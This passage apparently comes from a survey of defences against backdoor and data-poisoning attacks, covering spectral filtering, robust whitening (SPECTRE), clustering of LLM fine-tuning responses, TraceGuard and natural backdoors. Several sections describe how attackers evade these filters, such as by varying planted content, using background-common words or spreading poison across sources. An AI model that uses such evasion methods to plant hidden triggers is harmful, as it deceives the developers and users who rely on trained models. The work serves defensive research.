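In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the planted images came from one class but were given the label of another, such as aeroplanes labelled as birds. The trigger was a single coloured pixel or a small X or L shape. The researchers added 250 or 500 of these images to a class of 5,000 and counted how many remained after filtering.

For each of the eight triggers in the main results, at most 7 of 500 planted images survived filtering. When 250 were planted, between 0 and 57 survived. After retraining, the model gave triggered images the attacker's label less than one percentage point more often than a model trained on clean data did, and its accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%.

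With these simple triggers, the filter missed more planted images when the model had learned the backdoor less well. Among the attacks with 250 planted images, 57 survived the filter when the backdoor worked on 74% of triggered test images, 24 at 83%, and 7 to 10 at about 90%. None survived in the four attacks that worked at least 97.9% of the time.

The same procedure failed on raw pixels because the images varied too much. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the images in a class differ only in overall brightness, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the standard deviation along the brightness direction is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5 units. Changing one pixel moves an image by at most 1.7 units. The planted images in the experiments also showed a different kind of object, but the two differences together were still too weak a signal to detect.

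Training amplifies the signal from a trigger because the trigger predicts the attacker's label by itself, so training strongly favors representing it prominently. The effect appears in the singular values, which measure the spread along each direction. For clean images of cats, the two largest were 1,017 and 892. Adding planted images of cars raised them to 1,884 and 1,031, so one direction now had much more spread than any other. For birds and planted aeroplanes, the largest value rose less, from 1,194 to 1,613.

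The researchers also tested a more varied background by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and planting cars in it. The filter removed every planted image in all eight runs. When they planted pets among the cars instead, at most 6 planted images survived. Combining two kinds of animal therefore did not hide the cars, perhaps because training a network to give cats and dogs the same label does little to separate their representations. Detection depends on how much the representations vary, which can be much less than the variation a person sees in the images.

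### Activation clustering

Activation clustering, as *SAGE* describes it, divides the final-layer representations of each class into two clusters and flags the smaller one. This works if the planted examples form the clearest subgroup in the class. If the class already has two natural subgroups, the method may separate those instead and flag the ordinary examples in the smaller one.

Some defenders combine the two filters. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) uses the spectral method to find the dominant planted direction and clustering to look for unusual patterns that are not extreme along it. It then uses the suspicious examples to imitate the trigger and train the finished model to ignore it.

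### Whitening the background

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested the spectral signatures method on CIFAR-10 trucks labelled as deer, again with a single pixel as the trigger. With 500 planted images, the filter reduced the attack's success rate from 94% to 0.4%, but with 250 it reduced the rate only from 89% to 88%. With 125, the rate rose from 63% to 83%, because the filter removed clean images and left the planted ones. In the original experiments, the filter had caught at least 193 of 250 planted images for each of the eight main triggers, so its success must also depend on the classes, the trigger or the details of training.

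Hayase and colleagues traced the failures to the background distribution. The clean representations varied far more in some directions than in others, and the planted shift was commonly in a direction where they varied little. Along the direction of greatest variation, the representations of planted and clean images were similar.

Suppose, for example, that the clean representations have a standard deviation of 10 in one feature and 1 in the other. The planted examples make up 5% of the data, vary in the same way, and lie 8 units away in the narrow feature. A defender who looked at this feature would find them easily. But they raise its variance only from 1 to about 4, while the variance of the wide feature is 100. The spectral method therefore scores examples along the wide feature and removes clean examples at its extremes. The planted group would have to lie about 46 units away for the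 narrow feature to have the larger variance.

Whitening solves this by rescaling the data so that the clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, the wide feature's variance falls from 100 to 1 while the narrow feature's remains about 4, so the planted direction now has the greatest spread. Distances in the whitened data are the Mahalanobis distances of the previous section.

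The defender needs the covariance of the clean examples but has only the mixture. Whitening with the mixture's covariance gives both features a variance of exactly 1, because the rescaling also removes the planted group's contribution. Every direction then has the same variance, so the top singular vector is arbitrary. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase et al., 2022) uses a similar construction to prove that filtering along the top direction can fail to reduce the planted share, both without whitening and with ordinary whitening.

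SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, an algorithm designed so that a small share ε of arbitrary data can change its estimate only slightly. If the clean data follow a multidimensional bell curve and the sample is large enough, the error in the estimated covariance is at most proportional to ε log(1/ε), wherever the attacker puts the planted examples.

### The steps of SPECTRE

SPECTRE first reduces the number of dimensions, because robust estimation requires a sample size that grows with the square of that number. The CIFAR-10 representations had 4,096 dimensions, whose square is nearly 17 million, and each class had only 5,000 clean images. The algorithm keeps the k directions in which the data vary most. If k is too small, it may leave out the planted direction, and if k is too large, it includes directions where the clean examples have heavy tails, which mislead the estimator.

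No fixed k worked for every attack. With k = 20, the filter removed 76.5% of planted images on average, but none in the worst case. With k = 100, the average was 86.8% and the worst case 4%. Hayase and colleagues tried many values and chose the one that made the data look most anomalous after filtering and whitening. This raised the average to 98.2% and the worst case to 87.1%. The same procedure identified the attacker's target class in every attack that worked on more than a third of triggered images.

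After estimating the clean mean and covariance and whitening the data, SPECTRE gives each example a "quantum entropy" score:

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

Here h is the whitened representation, Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened data, I is the identity matrix, and ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction. The score gives more weight to directions whose variance exceeds the expected value of 1. With α = 0, the score is proportional to the squared length of h, which counts every direction equally. As α grows without limit, the score depends only on the top direction. The researchers used α = 4, which can catch planted examples that are spread over a few directions. In one test with 500 planted images, filtering by the top direction alone left 118 in the data, while filtering with α = 4 left none.

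To measure the effect of whitening, the researchers ran the algorithm without it, with ordinary whitening and with robust whitening:

| Trigger | Planted images | Removed without whitening | Removed with ordinary whitening | Removed with robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Two periodic patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
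| Corner patches on altered deer images | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |

Ordinary whitening can still succeed, as the last row shows. In the two-feature example, a planted item at the centre of its group is 3.8 standard deviations from the overall mean after ordinary whitening, compared with 8 from the clean mean after robust whitening. Its total distance may therefore be large enough to expose it even if no single direction stands out. With many features, variation in the other directions can easily hide a distance as small as 3.8.

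Wang and colleagues give a theoretical guarantee for this kind of filter. If both groups follow bell curves and the planted group varies less than the clean one, the Mahalanobis distance between their centres needs to grow only with about √log(1/ε) as the planted fraction ε shrinks, rather than with √(1/ε) as in the earlier condition. When ε falls from 5% to 0.05%, the earlier condition requires ten times the distance, while √log(1/ε) grows by a factor of only 1.6. But the guarantee also requires a sample size that grows with 1/ε³, so planted examples that are 100 times rarer require about a million times as much data.

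### The same filters on other data

*SPECTRE*'s near-perfect results come from CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on backdoored data from four image collections, using two networks and two distillation methods for each. Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images per class, and the attack put its trigger into those images. The test set held equal numbers of planted and clean images, so random guessing would be right half the time.

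SPECTRE's accuracy averaged 80% on SVHN's house numbers, ranging from 50% to 100%. It averaged 65% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 60% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on STL-10 (larger photographs). The original spectral method also did badly, giving planted images a lower average anomaly score than clean ones in 11 of the 16 combinations.

The ranking of the photographic collections fits the idea that a more varied background makes planted examples harder to detect, but the evidence is weak. Every accuracy is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that each was measured on only a few images. Robust estimation also assumes that most of the data are clean, so when half are planted, the estimator cannot identify which half is the background. Results varied widely even within one collection. On SVHN, with the same network, accuracy was 100% for one distillation method and 50% for the other.

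Wang and colleagues provide a better test of variety in the background. They studied federated learning, in which many users train a shared model without handing over their data. The images were handwritten digits, and malicious users tried to make the model read a 7 with a trigger as a 1. In one version, the researchers shuffled the images and dealt them out at random, so honest users had similar data. In the other, each user kept their own images, and users differed in how often each digit appeared. The defence filtered users with SPECTRE and stopped training early. The table gives the attack's success rate afterwards, as the share of malicious users rose from 15% to 45%:

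| What the server receives from each user | Similar users | Dissimilar users |
|---|---|---|
| One average representation of all digits | 2–13% | 57–74% |
| One average representation of the target digit | 0.7–5% | 3–11% |
| Separate representations of the target digit | — | 1–5% |

When each user's average covered all digits, the attack worked far better among dissimilar users. An honest user with many 4s has an unusual average, and such harmless differences hide the malicious users. Averaging only the target digit removes most of this variation and restores most of the protection. Splitting the background works well here because the server can group the data by digit. This reduces privacy, since the server learns more about each user's data.

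Filtering is also harder in software code, where Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested the spectral method on models that write summaries of Python functions. The backdoor made a model give a fixed, reassuring summary of any code that contained the trigger. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. The researchers compared the filter's usual settings with the best of 28 combinations of settings:

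| Trigger | Share poisoned | Attack success, usual settings | Attack success, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same code | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Always the same code | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Always the same code | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Code with random variation | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Code with random variation | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Code with random variation | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adapted to the surrounding code | 1% | 0% | 0% |
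| Adapted to the surrounding code | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted to the surrounding code | 10% | 39% | 14% |

The researchers chose the best settings by measuring the attack's success after retraining. A defender who does not know the trigger could not measure this, so these settings are those of an oracle detector.

The filter did worse with more poisoned examples, even though a larger group should be easier to find. Removing nine-tenths of the planted examples at a poisoning rate of 10% still leaves about as many as an attacker would plant at 1%, which was enough for a perfect attack. This is consistent with Le and colleagues' finding that the defence's success had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the share of planted examples removed, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean.

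The filter's performance also depended on how many singular vectors it used. At a poisoning rate of 1%, attacks succeeded 11% of the time on average when the filter used ten or more, but 98% of the time when it used three or fewer. This fits the variance formula. A rare planted group adds little variance, so its direction may rank below several directions of ordinary variation. At higher poisoning rates, using fewer singular vectors worked slightly better on average, but the difference was within the margin of error.

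Good results on one model did not carry over to Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model. With the usual settings, the three attacks still had success rates of 25% to 100% at a poisoning rate of 1%. Settings chosen with knowledge of the attack lowered two of these rates, but the attack that always used the same code stayed at 100%.

### Attacks that leave no gap

Whitening helps when ordinary variation hides the gap between planted and clean examples, but some attacks leave hardly any gap. *WaNet* (2021) and *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) each introduced an attack with a less conspicuous trigger and compared the spectral scores of planted and clean examples. Neither found enough separation for a defender to remove the planted ones. *WaNet* suggests that planted examples were easy to distinguish in older attacks because a few neurons dominated the response to the trigger. Both papers tested the original spectral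 method, so their results do not show that robust whitening would also fail.

Variety among the planted examples can weaken the signal too. Hayase and colleagues divided 500 planted images between two single-pixel triggers instead of using one. The original spectral method almost eliminated the attack when there was one trigger, but with two triggers the attack still succeeded 91% of the time. SPECTRE removed the backdoor in both cases.

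SPECTRE did less well against four later attacks in the experiments of *SAGE*. Each attack added a trigger to 500 CIFAR-10 images without changing their labels. In the older attacks with mislabelled images, a planted example differed from its class both in its trigger and in the object it showed. Here only the trigger was out of place. Three of the attacks also chose which images to alter, since some are more useful to an attacker than others. The table shows how often each attack succeeded after filtering and retraining:

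| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 27% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 34% |

Activation clustering was the best of these filters against Narcissus but useless against the other three attacks, although the background images came from the same collection each time. Success against a single attack is therefore weak evidence of a filter's general reliability. Some researchers argue that a trigger is just another feature of the data, in which case a gap need not exist. Filters of this kind also fail on planted text that shifts a model's opinions even though no example looks suspicious.

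### A small sample of verified examples

SAGE does better on three of the four attacks partly because it has more information. It assumes that someone has inspected a few images and found some of the planted ones. For CIFAR-10, the standard set has 22 verified images, two clean ones from each class and two planted ones. A network trained on a different collection, CIFAR-100, converts the images into representations. SAGE then gives each suspect image a score from 0 to 1 by a weighted vote of the verified images, with more weight for those that resemble it, and removes images that score at least 0.5.

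SAGE's results depended heavily on the choice of clean images. In tests on three attacks that use altered training images but no trigger, SAGE removed about 180 to 220 clean images when given a sample balanced across the classes, and about 1,500 to 2,200, or 3% to 4% of the clean data, when given a sample drawn without regard to class. With the unbalanced sample, it also needed about five verified planted images to find most of the others, compared with two for the balanced one. The exact numbers vary between runs. In the main experiments, which also used a balanced sample, SAGE removed between about 270 and 510 clean images.

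A likely reason is that a random sample can miss a whole class. If a defender draws 20 clean images at random from ten equally common classes, the chance of missing at least one class is almost 80%. The defender must then compare every clean image in a missing class with images of other things, and some of these clean images may most closely resemble a verified planted image. Each class has about 5,000 images, so even a modest error rate in one class produces hundreds of false positives.

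SAGE also depends on the verified planted images resembling those still hidden. An attacker could make the planted images more diverse, though each might then contribute less to the attack. The researchers consider this a more fundamental threat than imitating particular clean examples, but have not tested it.

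## When a varied background helps: searching for repetition instead of rarity

So far, variety in the ordinary data has mostly protected the attacker, but it can also help the defender. An attacker usually needs many planted examples that teach a model the same thing, and these may resemble one another more than ordinary examples do. A defender can then search for items that are too similar. Spectral filtering already relies on planted examples shifting in the same direction.

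Some defences are built on opposite assumptions about planted data. As *SAGE* describes them, EPIC drops training examples that are isolated from the rest, while FLARE splits the data into two clusters and flags the more stable one. If the planted examples form a tight cluster, EPIC will tend to keep them and discard unusual clean examples.

Suppose an attacker adds 50 identical items to 10,000 ordinary ones. If the ordinary items are spread evenly over a million kinds, each ordinary item exactly matches about 0.01 others on average, while each planted item matches the 49 other planted ones. If there are only ten kinds and the planted items belong to one of them, that kind has about 1,050 members instead of 1,000. This count typically varies by about 30 by chance, so the defender cannot tell that anything is wrong. A varied background helps here when two random ordinary items are unlikely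 to match. The probability that they match, Σ p(x)², is one in a million in the first case and one in ten in the second.

### Clustering responses by their words

*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to fine-tuning data, the pairs of prompts and responses that developers use to train an existing model further on a particular task. The researchers put triggers into some prompts and added a fixed, irrelevant sentence to their responses. In a question-and-answer dataset, for instance, some answers ended with "But I may be lying to you."

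The triggers were rare words, pairs of interjections or a particular sentence structure. The researchers' method, RFTC, ignores them and examines only the responses:

1. A small reference model answers each prompt.
2. The method divides the response in the training data into sentences. For each sentence, it calculates the share of two-word sequences that also occur in the reference model's answer.
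3. If the lowest share is below 10%, the response counts as suspicious.
4. The method converts each suspicious response into a TF-IDF vector.
5. It sorts the vectors into at most ten clusters, each around its own centre.
6. It treats the loosest cluster, where responses lie farthest from their centre on average, as clean and removes all the others.

TF-IDF stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". Each response's vector has one coordinate per vocabulary word, and that coordinate is large if the word is frequent in the response but rare in the others. Responses that share unusual words therefore have similar vectors. The added sentence gives planted responses several words in common, while two clean responses on unrelated subjects may share only words like "the", which have little weight.

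Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for responses with no words in common. If all vectors have length 1 and the average cosine similarity between two members of a large cluster is s, the members' mean squared distance from the cluster's centre is about 1 − s. If s is 0.5 for planted responses and 0.02 for clean ones, planted responses are typically 0.71 from their centre and clean ones 0.99 from theirs.

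The tests used two collections of Chinese–English translations and one of questions and answers, with 1% to 5% of the examples planted. The table gives the range of results across collections and triggers:

| Method | What it examines | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFTC | Repetition among responses | 95.9–99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GraCeFul | Clusters of gradients | 34–100% | 2–21% | 0–87% |
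| BERTScore method | Changes in output when the prompt changes | 7–91% | 24–74% | 0–94% |
| ONION (rare-word triggers only) | Words that make a prompt less predictable | 100% | 59–85% | 0% |

Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 80% to 99% of the time. ONION searches for rarity, and in varied text it found the planted words only by also flagging most of the clean examples. Chen and colleagues also tried translating prompts into another language and back. In one test this destroyed 99% of the triggers, but the attack still succeeded 58% of the time because the added sentences remained in the responses.

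Clustering works only if the planted examples make up a large enough share of the data. In samples of 10,000 translations where 5% were planted, clustering without the reference model caught about 98% of the planted examples with no false positives. Where 1% were planted, it flagged 23% to 44% of the clean examples. Filtering with the reference model before clustering keeps nearly all planted examples but only about 15% of clean ones, which raises the planted share from 1% to about 6%.

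Even so, the full method caught only 65% of the examples with rare-word triggers at the 1% rate. The attack used three different added sentences, so the method may have left one of the three groups in the clean cluster.

The method's false-positive rate also rises when nothing is planted. On clean data, it removed 4.7% of one translation collection, 0.04% of the other, and 9.4% of the questions and answers. Its last step removes every cluster except the loosest, whether or not the others contain planted content.

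### The argument from collective influence

In *TraceGuard* (2026), Li, Xiao and colleagues argue that successful planted content must have a shared effect on training, even if every example looks innocent. Let J measure how strongly the trained model shows the attacker's chosen behaviour, and suppose the attack succeeds only if the planted examples raise J by at least κ. The researchers group these examples by the patterns they share, such as a trigger or a false association between two concepts, and approximate the increase as

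R + ε Σ I(z).

Here ε is the planted share of the corpus. I(z) combines the fraction of planted examples that carry pattern z with their average effect on J, and R covers everything the approximation leaves out. If R is too small to make the attack succeed by itself, and there are m patterns, then at least one pattern must satisfy

I(z) ≥ (κ − |R|) / (εm).

The rarer the planted content, the more strongly some pattern must act on the model. The examples carrying that pattern can have this effect only if their gradients, the changes they would make to the model's parameters, do not cancel out. If 100 gradients of length 1 all point the same way, their average also has length 1, but if they are all perpendicular to each other, the average has length only 0.1.

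In a single linear layer, the similarity of two examples' gradients is the similarity of their representations multiplied by the similarity of the changes in the layer's output that would reduce their loss. Planted examples with the same target should call for similar output changes, so they reinforce one another most when their representations are also similar. A defender can therefore look for groups of examples that are similar in both ways.

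*Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for text. It traces backdoors to words, sentences or structures that recur across training examples, and reports that an upper bound on the backdoor's error falls as these elements recur more often. Its defence looks for highly duplicated elements and removes those that can activate a backdoor.

The argument does not guarantee that the defender will see any repetition. An attacker can use many patterns, which increases m and weakens the bound. In addition, the similarity that matters is inside the model under attack, but the defender usually measures similarity with another network.

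The assumption about R can fail too. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples that created no backdoor on its own could create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. In a toy model, the clean examples helped the model identify which feature was the trigger. Such interactions belong to R, so the planted examples do not fully determine the attack's strength.

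### How TraceGuard combines six features

TraceGuard filters collections of images paired with text. It converts both into vectors with publicly available networks, so the defender does not have to train the model under attack. For each example, it finds the ten nearest images and the ten nearest texts in the corpus, then computes six features:

| Feature | What it measures | Suspicious value |
|---|---|---|
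| Image-to-text support | Similarity between the example's text and the texts of its nearest images | Low |
| Text-to-image support | Similarity between the example's image and the images of its nearest texts | Low |
| Neighbour disagreement | Difference between the examples reached through image neighbours and then text neighbours, and those reached in the reverse order | High |
| Image–text support gap | Drop in similarity when the same neighbours are compared by their other half, text instead of image or the reverse | High |
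| Text-span frequency | Share of the corpus containing the example's most common short phrase | High |
| Text-span erasure gain | Largest increase in image-to-text support from deleting one phrase | High |

For example, if an attacker attached the same phrase to many unrelated photographs, the texts would be close together while the images would be far apart.

TraceGuard converts each feature to a percentile within the corpus and uses the percentiles to produce five rankings. The first uses the geometric mean of the two support features. The second uses the higher of the percentiles for erasure gain and frequency, and the third uses the higher of those for erasure gain and the support gap. The fourth uses neighbour disagreement alone, and the fifth uses the highest percentile among all six features.

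The method then counts how many rankings place each example in their top 10%. It chooses a ranking whose top examples also rank high in the others, and cuts it at one of eleven fixed fractions between 1% and 70%. The choice depends on the difference between the average count above the cut and the average count below it, weighted for group size.

Finally, TraceGuard looks for phrases that are common in this suspicious group but uncommon in the corpus. It can replace the group with all examples containing such phrases, or with a smaller group set apart by a sharp drop in a feature's value. In one attack, this stage raised the true-positive rate from 5% to 100% and cut the false-positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4%.

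Averaging the six percentiles works much worse, because five uninformative features can hide one revealing one. In five attacks where both versions removed the same number of examples, attack success rates were 24% to 100% with averaging and at most 3.2% with TraceGuard.

### Results on 19 attacks

Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of planted examples (at least 90% in every configuration) and 5.4% of clean ones. A filter that flags examples with unusual local density removed only 7.4% of planted examples and 3.8% of clean ones, so its flags were weak evidence of planting. The best of the other filters used a vision-language model to check whether each image and its text were consistent. It removed 46.9% of planted examples and 23.0% of clean ones.

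The researchers also weakened five of the attacks without changing the number of planted examples. TraceGuard's features distinguished planted examples more easily when the attacks were stronger, as the argument from collective influence predicts. The best feature differed between attacks, and for one attack even the best feature detected only 28% of planted examples at a false-positive rate of 5%.

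After retraining, attack success was at most 1% in 13 configurations and at most 10% in 17. But removing most of the planted examples did not always stop the attack. In one configuration, TraceGuard removed 91% of them, yet attack success rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate run, removing every planted example reduced attack success to 1.6%.

### Filtering corpora with nothing planted

Li, Xiao and colleagues also ran the filter on clean data. CC3M contains images and descriptions from the web, COCO contains photographs with captions written for the collection, and CIRR is a collection for image retrieval. The mixed corpus had equal numbers of examples from CC3M, CIRR and the training and validation parts of COCO. The table shows the percentage removed, both overall and according to how many of the six features put an example in their most suspicious 10%:

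| Clean corpus | Overall | No features | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 5.00 | 2.81 | 1.57 | 8.71 | 43.46 |
| COCO training | 10.00 | 9.90 | 9.72 | 10.52 | 12.09 |
| COCO validation | 5.01 | 5.45 | 4.78 | 3.87 | 2.82 |
| Mixed | 20.00 | 15.39 | 24.07 | 32.59 | 34.81 |

Agreement among several features is poor evidence of an attack. In CC3M, TraceGuard removed 43% of the clean examples with at least three extreme features.

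Losses in the mixed corpus were very uneven:

| Source | Removed when filtered alone | Removed within the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 5.00% | 41.42% |
| CIRR | Not tested | 25.77% |
| COCO training | 10.00% | 7.07% |
| COCO validation | 5.01% | 5.73% |

The share of CC3M examples that TraceGuard removed rose by a factor of 8.3, for two reasons. TraceGuard removed 20% of the mixture instead of 5%, a factor of 4. It also removed CC3M examples at about 2.1 times the mixture's average rate, so CC3M, a quarter of the corpus, accounted for just over half of the removals.

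Percentile ranking probably explains much of this concentration. When CC3M is ranked alone, only 10% of its examples can be in the top 10%. In the mixture, the top 10% of the whole corpus can hold up to 40% of CC3M's examples, if they differ enough from the other sources. Mixing may also change the nearest neighbours. A CC3M image may now be closest to COCO photographs with captions in a different style, which would lower its image-to-text support. The researchers did not test these explanations separately.

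Variety therefore helps this kind of search when ordinary items are scattered, but can hurt when they form groups of their own. The attack experiments add only weak evidence for this. TraceGuard's highest false-positive rate, 16.2%, was on a corpus that combined everyday photographs with chest X-rays, but it removed only 5.8% of the clean examples from another two-source corpus.

Filtering each source separately would probably spare many CC3M examples. However, an attacker could spread planted examples across the sources, leaving fewer in each to form a detectable group.

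### Repetition in ordinary data

Templates, standard phrases and popular subjects also repeat, so a defender needs to know how much repetition is normal. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) measured how much this knowledge helps by searching the responses of fine-tuned models. In the poisoned models, an attacker had made certain content appear whenever the model did a particular task, such as writing a short verse. The method looked for a word or phrase that occurred in at least 60% of responses to that task.

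When the task was known, the method excluded words that the base model, the version before fine-tuning, also used on that task. It detected 64 of 108 poisoned models and raised no false alarms in 430 tests on clean models. Without the comparison to the base model, it detected 107 poisoned models but raised 96 false alarms.

The 64 detections included 49 of the 53 attacks that worked at least 60% of the time. Three of those 53 attacks planted the word "Birds" in verse, and the method missed two of them. The base model also used this word when writing verse. An attacker can therefore hide repetition by choosing something already common in the background.

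### Planted content that varies

Repetition is harder to find when planted examples differ from one another, and some planted text influences a model without any visible repetition. Sun and colleagues compared three kinds of attack, with 36 models for each. The method detected 22 models when the attack planted one fixed name or term, 25 when it planted one fixed sentence, and 17 when it planted varying members of a category, such as countries in Central America. For 12 of those 17 models, the method succeeded only because other words, such as "shiny", happened to recur in the planted training responses.

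Varied wording helped attackers evade TraceGuard in only some attacks. Against two attacks, TraceGuard removed every planted example even when the attacker used up to eight alternative phrasings. Against a third, using two phrasings reduced TraceGuard's true-positive rate from 100% to 12.7%. Without a defence, the two-phrasing version of this attack succeeded 34% of the time on average, compared with 26% for the original, although results varied widely between training runs.

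Changing both images and text sometimes weakened the attack. One version reduced TraceGuard's true-positive rate from 100% to 1%, but the attack's success without a defence also fell from 87% to 8%. This supports the argument from collective influence, though the third attack shows that evading detection need not weaken an attack this much.

Several attacks in one corpus create a similar problem because TraceGuard removes only one final group. When two attacks each contributed 300 of 100,000 examples, it caught all the planted examples from one attack and 4.7% from the other. In a mixture of four attacks with equal numbers of examples, it caught at least 90% from three attacks and under 1% from the fourth, which it had caught completely in the two-attack mixture.

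Detection also depends on which network the defender uses to represent the examples. For that same attack, replacing one public network with another lowered the true-positive rate from 100% to 1%. A defender's network may not give planted examples similar representations even when they repeat the same pattern.

### Small numbers of planted examples

Filters that cluster data struggle when there are too few planted examples to form a group, as Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *GradSentry*. They can also fail when most examples are planted, because the clean examples then form the smaller cluster. *GradSentry* measures how evenly each example's gradient spreads across directions, without comparing examples to each other. It caught all planted examples at rates from 1% to 90%, though with more false positives on some data. Every attack in its tests used the same misleading output, so the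 results do not show how well it would detect more varied planted content.

TraceGuard's detection rate varied irregularly with the planted share. In one attack's test, it caught no planted examples at any of the four shares below 5%, even though it removed 10% of each corpus, and caught all of them at 20%. Yet in the main experiments, it caught every planted example from the same attack when they made up only about 0.3% of a different corpus. For another attack, the true-positive rate fell from 100% at a planted share of 10% to 3.4% at 20%. The minimum share needed for detection in one corpus may therefore not apply to another.

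Searching for repetition is harder in a larger corpus. Ordinary phrases repeat more often as the corpus grows, but Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted examples an attacker needs barely changes. Suppose an ordinary phrase occurs in one document in 100,000. In a corpus of one million documents, it occurs about 10 times, so a planted phrase with 250 occurrences ranks far above it. In a corpus of 100 million, the ordinary phrase occurs about 1,000 times and outranks the planted one.

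## Triggers that look like natural features, and the limits of universal detection

Filters that search for a gap and filters that search for repetition both miss some attacks. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that every filter will miss some. A classifier learns whatever features predict its labels, including triggers. Unless the defender assumes something about the clean data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a planted feature from a natural one.

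### Hats, tennis balls and jeans

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a photograph of something else then made the trained model more likely to classify it as a cat. Because hats already appeared in a few ImageNet photographs, and every altered image still showed a correctly labelled cat, it is not obvious that a filter should flag such images.

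A natural feature can act as a trigger even if nobody planted it. ImageNet has a class called "tennis ball", and adding a small tennis ball to another photograph can make an ordinary model choose that class. Deer antlers have a similar effect on models trained on CIFAR-10. An attacker can exploit these features without changing the training data.

Such natural backdoors seem to be common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data, including text models. According to *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), researchers have also found natural backdoors in code models, although few have looked for them there.

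Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched two public image collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that often appear beside other objects. Jeans, for example, appear with skateboards, guitars and motorcycles. They created working backdoors by changing only the labels of such photographs. Since every photograph was genuine, a detector that ignored the labels would have had nothing unusual to find.

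Studies of language models' internals give the argument only partial support. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, examined models with a planted trigger that switches the output language. They compared the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in representing the output language. They found that the two groups shared three to six heads, depending on the comparison.

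However, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that in the middle layers of one of these models, the trigger's signal is orthogonal to the direction that represents natural language. A defence that searched those layers for signs of French would miss it. A trigger can therefore share some components with a natural feature but be represented differently.

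### What existing defences assume

Robust statistics offers guarantees against planted data, but only for clean data with a known kind of shape, such as a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume instead:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Planted and clean examples have separable representations | An attacker who knows the defence can design examples that leave no gap |
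| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small change to the image | A larger trigger can look natural, as the hat does |
| Planted examples do not help the model classify clean ones | Correctly labelled planted examples may help |
| Features with many supporting examples are enough for good accuracy | Some useful features appear in only a few examples |

The last assumption conflicts with the long tail of rare examples in ordinary data. One defence of this kind, by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, trains separate models on different parts of the data and takes a vote. Suppose there are 50 parts and the models vote 40 to 10 for the correct label. Each planted example affects only one part, so 14 planted examples can at worst narrow the vote to 26 to 24, which still gives the correct label.

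But if the training set contains only 20 photographs of a rare dog breed, at most 20 of the 50 models will be trained on any of them, which is too few for a majority. The vote limits the influence of any small group of examples, whether or not an attacker planted them. Khaddaj and colleagues note that such methods can therefore guarantee protection against only a small number of planted examples if the model is to remain accurate.

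### Searching for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature as a function that equals 1 for inputs that contain it and 0 for all others. A feature's support is the set of training examples that contain it.

To define strength, they consider models trained on random subsets of the data. Let g(k) be the average performance on an example with the feature when the training subset contains k other examples with it. They measure performance by the margin, which is the model's score for the example's given label minus its highest score for any other label. The feature's strength is the gain from one more supporting example:

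s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

They assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature supported by as many examples. A successful attack must raise g from a low value with no planted examples to a high value with all of them, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. They add that if a natural feature were stronger, it would be a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first.

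This last step depends on the defender's aim. A developer who wants a model without exploitable shortcuts should treat both features alike, but an investigator who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the data should distinguish between them.

The detector works as follows:

1. Train many models on random subsets of the suspect data.
2. For each training example, estimate how much the presence of every other example raises or lowers the margin on it.
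3. Estimate the strength of any candidate group as the average effect of its members on one another, minus the average effect of outsiders on its members.
4. Search for groups with high estimated strength, starting from 1,000 random groups for each of several sizes.
5. Score each example by how often it appears in the groups found, with less weight for larger groups, and remove the highest-scoring examples.

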